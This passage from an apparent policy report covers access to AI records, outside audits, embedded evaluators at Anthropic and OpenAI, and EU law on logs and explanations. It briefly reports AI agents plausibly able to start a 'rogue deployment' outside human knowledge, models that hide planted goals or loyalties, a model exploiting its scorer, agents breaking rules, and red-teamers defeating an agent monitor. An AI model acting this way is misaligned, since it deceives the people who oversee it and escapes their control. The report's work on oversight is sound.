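This reasoning fails when nobody can fix the weakness, for example when an agent has found a general way to evade monitoring. Warning more operators would then do little to protect them, and each new reader would add to the risk. Details of such a weakness should stay with cleared authorities, who should review the restriction at set intervals.

### METR's four classes

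METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, often before their release, has had to sort records of this kind in practice. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two security incidents at the organisation after it had dealt with them, and set out a simplified version of how it classifies data:

| METR's class | What it contains | Nearest access level |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that METR has released | Public |
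| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Named parties: METR's researchers |
| Sensitive model access | Results from private models, and any that include hidden chains of thought | Named parties behind information barriers |
| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | Named parties behind information barriers |

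METR also classes results as sensitive if a developer has switched off a model's safeguards for testing. A transcript from a public model can therefore be classed as more sensitive because the safeguards were off or because it includes the hidden reasoning.

These classes rank data by sensitivity, whereas the sorting test starts with what people need to know. The difference matters most for internal incidents, which METR places in the same class as trade secrets. That makes sense for an organisation that sees such information only because companies allow it to, but outsiders harmed by an incident may have a strong claim to learn about it. METR's published description also includes no end date for restrictions and no way to appeal them. A law would have to add both, along with a level for cleared authorities.

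Auditors can publish conclusions drawn from restricted evidence without releasing all of that evidence, as air-accident investigators do. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. One published conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

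METR's second security incident shows how a sound classification can fail. In May 2026 METR accidentally exposed a query tool through its public transcript viewer, and a bug made unpublished results accessible. The database was supposed to contain only generic material, but it also included some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had been probing METR's systems at about the same time, but METR found no evidence that they had read any non-public data. The labels did not protect records stored in the wrong place, so an operator needs to check what its databases contain.

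### Too much secrecy

An employee who releases a harmful record may lose her job, but she is unlikely to be punished for withholding a harmless one. This encourages over-classification, which means restricting access to records more than the potential harm justifies. Companies may also over-classify deliberately. Cofone and Strandburg quote earlier legal research that found companies learn to label embarrassing information a trade secret because the label can delay or block requests.

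Cofone and Strandburg propose treating arguments for secrecy based on trade secrets and gaming as rebuttable, so the operator would have to justify them. If an insurer's fraud score is little better than chance, there is almost nothing worth copying or protecting from gaming, and the public has more reason to see how it works. The insurer could also disclose that an earlier claim raises the score, since customers can't change their past. Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy is sometimes best for society, when a better rule that people couldn't game would be too difficult or expensive to design.

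ICAO recommends that authorities record their reasons for each decision so that later cases can refer to them. It also advises drafting the reasons before making the decision, since people who write them afterwards can easily make them fit the result. An insurer could also have an outside reviewer draw 100 restricted records at random each year and publish how many should have been more widely available. If the number is 30, the insurer should reclassify that type of record.

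### Harmless records that identify people together

A record can pass the test on its own and still do harm when someone combines it with others. Suppose the insurer publishes that it denied seven water damage claims in one village in May. A regulator later reports that six of them came from customers whose policies were more than a year old. The seventh must have come from a newer customer. If only one family has moved to the village in the past year, the neighbours know whose claim it was.

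Trask and colleagues use the term "output privacy" to mean that the recipient of a result can't use it to work out the private information behind it. Removing names isn't enough to ensure this in a small community. ICAO warns that de-identification can fail in countries with few aviation workers, because colleagues may recognise the people involved.

Refusals and denials can reveal facts too. In a February account of how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something. If listeners know that METR is testing a model from one of four companies, and an employee denies that it comes from three of them, the listeners can infer that it comes from the fourth. METR therefore gives unreleased models animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", and staff use these even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they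 mean.

The fourth step of the sorting test must therefore account for what each group of readers already knows. The insurer can merge small groups before publishing totals, and compare each new release with earlier ones, including the regulator's. The log of readings also needs an access level. An entry showing that the fraud police opened a file on Tuesday could warn a suspect, so the insurer might publish only the number of readings each month and show the individual entries to the auditor.

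### Operators that sort their own records

The operator usually sorts the records first, because it creates them and knows what they contain. This gives it power over evidence of its own mistakes. ICAO warns of a conflict of interest even when an accident investigation body decides whether an aviation regulator may use a record, if the body isn't independent of that regulator. The insurer has a much worse conflict when it decides who may read the proof that its agent denied claims without authority.

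Loose definitions make this easier to exploit. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, complains that Annex 13 doesn't define "cockpit voice recordings", so each state can decide which recordings to protect. The pilots want protection for anything recorded in the cockpit. An insurer could use a similar gap to restrict too many records or to leave one out. It might decide that the messages between a handler and the agent weren't part of the decision record, so nobody would know to ask for them.

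An operator can also hide a document by releasing it among too many others. Pasquale gives the example of a firm that answers a request for information with 30 million pages. An insurer that published every system log from May could claim to be completely open, but hardly anyone would find the expired waiver. The test should therefore require the operator to identify the records that answer the question.

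ICAO notes that a legislature can apply the balancing test once to a whole category of records and write the result into law. The insurer would then use the legislature's categories. It would still need an outside reviewer to check samples and hear appeals, and that reviewer would need oversight too, because she would have wide access to other people's secrets. The log of readings partly solves this problem, provided that someone else checks which files she opened and why.

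## Who inspects, how deeply and on what terms

An inspector can read every file the insurer gives her and still reach the wrong conclusion if the insurer chose the files, the questions or the inspector. The terms on which outsiders may examine AI companies became a matter of public dispute in the autumn of 2026.

### The steps of an inspection

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the insurer's agent kept to its €2,000 limit in May, and sends a team of inspectors.

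| Step | In this inspection | Who could bend it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The regulator orders the inspection and names the rule to check | The insurer, if it takes part voluntarily and can end the inspection |
| Scope | The agent's denials in May, with approvals and waivers | The insurer, by offering April, when a waiver covered larger denials |
| Vetting | The regulator checks the inspectors' skills, background and financial ties | The insurer, by rejecting a tough inspector as a security risk |
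| Access | The team works in a secure room or over a monitored connection | The insurer, by limiting hours or supplying poor search tools |
| Queries | The team searches records, re-runs decisions and questions staff | The insurer, by choosing which staff answer |
| Findings | The team reports what it found and what it couldn't check | The inspectors, if they hope for more work from the insurer |
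| Redaction | The insurer marks its secrets, and someone checks the marks | The insurer, by marking its mistakes as secrets |
| Publication | The regulator releases the report | The insurer, by asking for delay, or the regulator, if the report embarrasses it |

Other industries have ways to stop visiting auditors from taking confidential information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list on-site reading rooms, escorts, accounts that close automatically and logs of the files each visitor opens. Hurel and colleagues base their controls partly on assuming a breach, which means planning as if an intruder will get in. An inspector's account might therefore give her access only to the denials from May and expire when the inspection ends. But the insurer could learn what she suspects from a log of her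 searches, so the regulator should hold the log.

A trusted execution environment can sometimes replace a secure inspection room. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used one at Google to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite while keeping the test questions and the model's weights confidential. The method works well for a fixed test, but less well when an inspector wants to follow an unexpected lead.

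Inspectors also need to talk to employees. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The documents included a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team.

An inspector who depends on a company for access can still criticise it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of another Anthropic risk report and said that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how its questions were phrased.

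Each company that participated in METR's Frontier Risk Report approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Under these terms, a company can keep readers from seeing non-public evidence for a conclusion, even though it can't change the conclusion itself.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but delaying a finding that the insurer's agent ignored its limit would protect only the insurer.

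### How deep the inspection goes

An inspector with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers, but can't look inside it. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones. They may also mistake the cause of an answer because they don't know how the developer designed the model. An inspector might send the insurer's agent 500 invented claims and find that it denies most of those involving old pipes. She couldn't tell whether the model had learned this in training or was following an instruction.

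Asking the model about its behaviour isn't enough either. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a hidden loyalty, that the models don't disclose when asked. In an earlier experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers, then asked four teams who didn't know about this training to investigate the model. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in *Conflict of interest*, auditors uncovered the goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. The experiment was small, with four teams and one planted goal, but the result fits Casper's argument.

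Charnock and colleagues divide outside evaluators' access into three levels, according to how deeply they may examine a model. The access levels for records instead determine who may read the records.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | What it could add in the homeowner's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | Whether the model denies similar claims |
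| AL2, grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each candidate word, and substantial information about training and safeguards | A release with a significant jump in capability | How close the model came to approving the claim |
| AL3, white-box | Weights, activations, the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive documentation | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Whether something in training taught the model to distrust such claims |

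More access brings more risk. The probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size and design, and evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with safeguards that other industries already use.

Evaluators' access varies in time as well as depth, and deep access helps little without time to design tests that use it. Some evaluations last more than 20 working days, but the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

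Even full access to the model wouldn't reveal the insurer's expired waiver, which is in the company's approvals. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many risks at AI developers depend on the procedures and controls around a model, and that some arise while staff use it internally, long before release. Apollo therefore argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack.

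The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that, after that attack, METR said investigators of a serious incident should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data with automated classifiers to find out how often similar behaviour occurred in training and whether a particular training run reinforced it. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This work could take weeks or months, so METR also proposes narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

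### The case for internal audit

No company could host an outside investigation that deep every month, but an internal audit team works there all year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies already have such teams.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's decision-making. For the insurer, a model audit would test whether the agent misreads plumbers' reports, and a systems audit would test whether the log captures every tool call. An audit of decision-making would establish who may raise the agent's limit and who checks that a waiver has ended. Results for the model go out of date fastest, because developers change models often and attackers find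 new ways around the safeguards, while approval rules change much less.

Because outsiders tend to distrust internal audits, Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them can see. The team's reports would also give outside inspectors a place to start, as the draft critique at Anthropic did for METR.

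### How many records to read

Inspectors can count every denial above €2,000 by searching the log. But they can recognise some faults, such as a misread plumber's report, only by reading the file, so they need to look for those in a sample of files.

The arithmetic is the same as for a checker who re-runs random claims. If a share p of the records contains the fault, n random records are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one fault with probability c, the inspectors need

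n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% probability, this gives:

| Share of records with the fault | Random records to read |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If an inspector reads a sample of 2,995 claim files and finds no fault, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 claims have one. The size of the log barely affects this result as long as the log is much larger than the sample. At ten minutes a file, the reading would take her about 62 working days. The insurer handled about 310,000 claims in May, so her result would still be consistent with up to about 310 faults.

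She can check fewer files if she knows where errors are likely. Suppose 310 reports were misread, all of them among the 6,200 claims with handwritten reports. The error rate in that group is 5%, so a random sample of 59 of its files would have a 95% chance of including at least one misread report. She should still draw part of the sample from the whole log, because the errors might not be limited to handwritten reports.

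The formula assumes that she recognises a fault whenever she sees one. If she notices it only half the time, she needs about 6,000 files instead of 3,000. Some faults may not be visible in the part of the record she reads. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules* (2026), agents recommended suppliers under a regulation that required certified ones. The agents mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning for 96% of the 6,743 recommendations that broke it. An inspector who read only the reasoning would miss the other 4% however many files she opened, but she could find them by checking each supplier against the list of certified ones. The models that broke the rule least often did not always leave the clearest evidence.

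Inspectors also have to decide how often to inspect. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about one release in three. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for the risk of misaligned agents, assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

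### What inspection does to behaviour

Inspections can prevent some violations and lead people to hide others. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly denies 300 claims a month for lack of documents, and managers learn that inspectors will sample its denials. The managers prevent 200 of these errors, leave 60 in the log as denials, and record the other 40 as claims that customers withdrew. The inspectors would see an 80% fall, from 300 to 60, when the real fall was 67%, from 300 to 100. Inspectors can guard against this by also sampling related categories, such as withdrawn claims, and phoning some of the customers.

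AI can read far more files than inspectors can, but this doesn't always help. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that invests in detection and a firm that may cause harm. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can pay to redesign the violation, and the regulator must then detect it again. The model has three stable outcomes: the firm complies, it causes harm until the regulator recognises the violation, or it keeps redesigning. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring may give the regulator more work without reducing the total harm. That level rises if the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply.

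False alarms make this worse when people have to review what the AI flags. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims contain a serious fault, and the regulator's staff can read 60 files a day. One monitor catches 9 of the faults and flags 0.5% of sound claims, or about 59 files in total. The staff can read them all and find the 9 faults. A more sensitive monitor catches all 10 faults but flags 3% of sound claims, or about 310 files in total. If the staff read 60 of those at random, they will find about two faults. Jin and colleagues conclude that precision matters as much as detection when review capacity is limited.

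Their paper is theoretical, but evidence from one real programme is more encouraging. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, studied electronic reporting and automated checks for facilities that discharge pollution. Reports became more complete, and discharges fell. Reported violations rose, which could be mistaken for failure. The results also suggest that state inspectors focused more on plants with recent violations.

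AI agents may react to inspection as well. In an experiment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026), researchers told some agents that a human auditor reviewed their chat. Those agents posted twice as much about their own tasks, mostly to report a contradictory test, as if the auditor could help. They also cheated slightly less, although the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory. An inspector who reads agents' messages to one another should therefore find out what the agents knew about the inspection.

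### Who pays, who chooses and who checks

If the insurer pays its inspector and can replace her next year, she has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture raises this concern. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

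Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. The company would pay them no fee, but it would still choose its inspectors. A regulator could instead collect a levy from every insurer and assign the inspectors. Some laws already provide for statutory audits or registers of approved auditors.

An audit can also lack independence for technical reasons. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) grades an audit by whether the reviewer is separate from the system under review, whether the two use different models and whether the evidence is independent. In its example, an agent checks invoices against orders and deliveries. If the agent reports on itself, the audit scores zero on all three criteria. If the company's internal auditors use a second agent to repeat the checks, the reviewer and evidence scores rise to one. But if both agents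 come from the same model family, the overall grade is still zero, because they may make the same mistakes. A zero seems harsh when the auditors have read some of the files themselves. The scheme also requires a named person to sign the audit.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same. The negotiations that followed were difficult. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Someone familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant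 to judging a model's risks.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety. Apollo's is the best documented of OpenAI's agreements. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) gives the terms at Anthropic. The main accounts of the terms at OpenAI are Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and the company statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

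| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company computers and office space | Six people for four months |
| Material | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors use them | Code, training data, logs and model versions, within agreed models, periods and questions |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
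| Staff | May talk to METR as to a colleague, except about the excluded subjects | OpenAI approves whom Apollo may interview, and Apollo can ask for others |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Reply to redaction | METR may say publicly whether it was justified | Apollo may explain how it affects the conclusions |

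Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data or request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both agreements also let the evaluator describe what the company left out, which helps readers judge how far to trust the rest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential.

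Interviews are the weakest part of Apollo's agreement. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a safety monitor was off for a weekend, but the logs are inconclusive and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI power over evidence that only its staff can supply.

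The agreement drew criticism within days. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors had no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they could see what employees discuss with one another. In the same report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that, by OpenAI's own account, METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

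Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes this but compares it to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but calling it an independent inspection would be misleading.

Anthropic also gives some external evaluators much less favorable terms than it gives METR. It sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, so the company could block their reports.

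Some outsiders have already had deep access to AI companies. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. As written, METR's terms at Anthropic come close to what the companies pledged in September, while Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall well short.

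### Keeping closed inspections honest

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a public authority, and the bank can't choose them or send them away. METR is not a cleared authority, and its access depends on Anthropic's consent.

Clearance doesn't guarantee honest oversight either. Committees in both houses of Congress oversee American intelligence agencies. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not "wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that the agency was collecting phone records in bulk, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public learned of it that June from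 documents leaked by Edward Snowden. An overseer in Wyden's position needs a lawful way to say that a public statement is false, even if the details must stay secret. METR's right to dispute redactions partly meets this need.

A secure room can also fail to protect the inspectors' work. Senate intelligence committee staff investigating the CIA's treatment of detainees read the agency's documents on computers it provided. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed the Senate staff's part of the network. METR's team at Anthropic also works on company computers. This is convenient and protects Anthropic's secrets, but the evaluators' notes and drafts should be kept where the company can't read them.

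Judges who hear only one side depend on that side to be accurate. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined a sample of 29 applications that the FBI had prepared for the surveillance court. For four of them, the FBI couldn't produce the file meant to support its claims. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, though the department later judged most of them minor. The sample was small, but it revealed a problem that the court's ordinary procedure had not. Someone else should likewise re-check a few of an AI inspector's cases, starting from the original records instead of her summary.

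Congress changed the procedures of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2015. The court can now appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and officials must review its significant opinions for release. An AI company and its evaluators could write similar duties into a contract, such as appointing an opposing expert and publishing findings by default. But unlike an intelligence agency bound by law, the company could end these duties by declining to renew the contract.

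## What the law requires to be kept, shown and withheld

An AI company can end a voluntary inspection by not renewing the contract, but it can't opt out of a statute. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed statute on AI records. Its logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

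The agent that denied the homeowner's water damage claim probably isn't a high-risk system. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims on home insurance. The homeowner therefore has to rely mainly on data protection law. If the same insurer used an agent to price her health insurance, the Act's high-risk rules would apply to it, but not before December 2027.

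### Records that companies must keep

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its everyday operation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify a format or list of fields, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. A health insurer might log every price its agent quoted and every error, but not the instructions or documents behind a price. The insurer could argue that this log served all three purposes, but an investigator couldn't use it to reconstruct any of the agent's decisions.

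Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. If police stop the wrong man, an investigator can retrieve the image and the names of the officers who confirmed the match. The minimum doesn't include what the officers saw on their screens, how long they looked, or the image of a wanted man the system failed to recognise.

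Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name, so an insurer that builds its own agent can be both provider and deployer. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the consumer the outcome.

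Six months is also short compared with the time regulators have to act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, impose fines up to five years after an infringement. A company could lawfully delete its logs four and a half years before that period ended. The AI Office can order a company it supervises to retain data and documents, but it can't recover what the company has already deleted.

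Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident. An operator under investigation would find a tamper-evident log much easier to defend, but an ordinary log still has value as evidence because investigators can compare it with other companies' records. The Help Net Security article, whose writer is building a tool for signing agents' logs, overstates the case when it argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed.

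Technical standards could fill in these details. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act which that standard covers. Two relevant standards, prEN 18229-1 on logging and human oversight and ISO/IEC DIS 24970 on system logging, were still drafts in April 2026.

The European Union postponed its high-risk AI rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, giving late standards as one reason. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

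Many systems will remain exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Once a company has lawfully sold a single unit, it can keep selling the same type and model. This gives companies a reason to release a system in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Developers of AI agents often replace the underlying model and keep the product name, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change.

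The United States has no comparable logging rule for AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a September 2026 proposal that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for securing agents and generating tamper-proof logs of their actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

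### What the affected person can demand

The homeowner's best legal option is Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The insurer's AI agent denied her claim without a human handler, so the rule should apply.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this duty in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually used to reach the result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it,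 but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

To give the homeowner that kind of explanation, the insurer would have to re-run her claim with a lower fraud score, using her stored file and the same version of the model. The right to an explanation therefore depends partly on records that the GDPR doesn't expressly require the insurer to keep for this purpose.

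Dun & Bradstreet claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't settle the question in advance by always putting trade secrets first. The ruling provides an appeal to someone outside the company, which the sorting test for access to records also requires.

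An insurer might try to avoid the duty by having a handler click "approve" on every denial, so that the decision is no longer solely automated. The Court had already limited this tactic in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to the company that gave the homeowner a fraud score of 0.81.

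Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions that a person made using a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but it has little practical effect while the rules that define high-risk systems are on hold. The exemption for older systems applies to the whole regulation, so it appears to cover Article 86 too. In 2029, two people refused after similar systems assessed them could have different rights because one system went on sale a month before the other.

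Under Regulation B, American lenders generally have 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal, and they must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Lenders must send these adverse-action notices without being asked, so the notices reach people who wouldn't have known to ask. But the lender writes the notice and doesn't have to include the underlying records, so the applicant can't check whether the stated reasons are complete.

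### What authorities and researchers can demand

European authorities can see far more than the affected person can. Their powers depend on whether they are investigating an AI system or the general-purpose model behind it (a model that can do many kinds of task).

| Power in the AI Act | What it covers | What the authority can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74 | High-risk systems | Documentation, training and test data, and sometimes source code | The authority must need the material for its task |
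| Article 75a | Systems whose provider also developed the model, and AI in very large online platforms, with some exceptions | Access to premises, records, staff and the system | A national court may have to authorise an on-site inspection |
| Article 91 | General-purpose models | Documents and information | The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| Article 92 | General-purpose models | Access to the model itself | Earlier information must be insufficient, or the Commission must be investigating systemic risks |

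The European Commission's *Article 74* lets an authority demand source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and if tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. It doesn't mention weights, which would often be more useful than source code for assessing an agent built on a language model because they largely determine how the model behaves.

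*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a general-purpose model's weights and source code, access to its hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. The Commission can also require every level of access that the developer's employees have, which is more than Apollo Research can count on at OpenAI. It can make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's access, so that the company can't track what the inspectors look at.

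The AI Office also has strong powers over systems. Its officials can copy records, seal premises, ask staff for explanations, and record the answers. A company that resists a binding order can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026, and issued its first binding requests for information that month. The AI Office doesn't supervise most systems that companies build on someone else's model. When an insurer uses a high-risk system in its financial services, its national financial supervisor normally oversees that system, and may know much less about language models than about insurance.

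Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also get the documentation. Since the European Union adopted the Omnibus, they make requests under the AI Act through the authority that supervises the system, and that authority must obtain the material from the company where necessary. An equality body could use this route to investigate whether a health insurer's prices penalised an ethnic minority. These bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly.

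A different law, the Digital Services Act, gives vetted independent researchers a right of access. Under Article 40, they can request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks. A national regulator checks their independence, funding and data security, and they must publish their results free of charge. A platform that objects because of trade secrets or security has to propose another way to provide the data. Researchers can use this right to study an AI system that recommends posts on a large social network, but the AI Act gives them no equivalent right to study an insurer's denials.

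### What authorities and companies can withhold

The AI Act already requires different information for different readers. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how developers of general-purpose models must prepare documentation for authorities, information for companies that build on their models, and a public summary of the training content. Sensitive details go to smaller audiences, which must keep them confidential.

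Article 78 imposes that duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. The duty protects trade secrets and source code, subject to exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). These exceptions include press freedom and revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An official who has seen an insurer's fraud-detection formula therefore can't publish it unless an exception applies.

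The strictest confidentiality rules protect police, immigration and asylum authorities. When they are the providers of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it. Most of the EU's planned database of high-risk systems will be public, but systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

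Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can impede the Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic facts about how a system works are trade secrets. In its own proceedings, the European Commission can make companies identify which passages they consider confidential, and it then decides whether a defendant's need to see a document outweighs the harm of disclosing it. It can show unredacted files to a few named outside lawyers and experts who don't work for the defendant. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on infringements, with the names of the parties and any penalties. The company therefore doesn't control the redactions, though the public still has to trust the authority that does.

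California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them decide what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These records give a later investigator something to check. The state's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports and internal risk assessments that developers send to officials, so journalists can't use it to get them.

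### Who may audit

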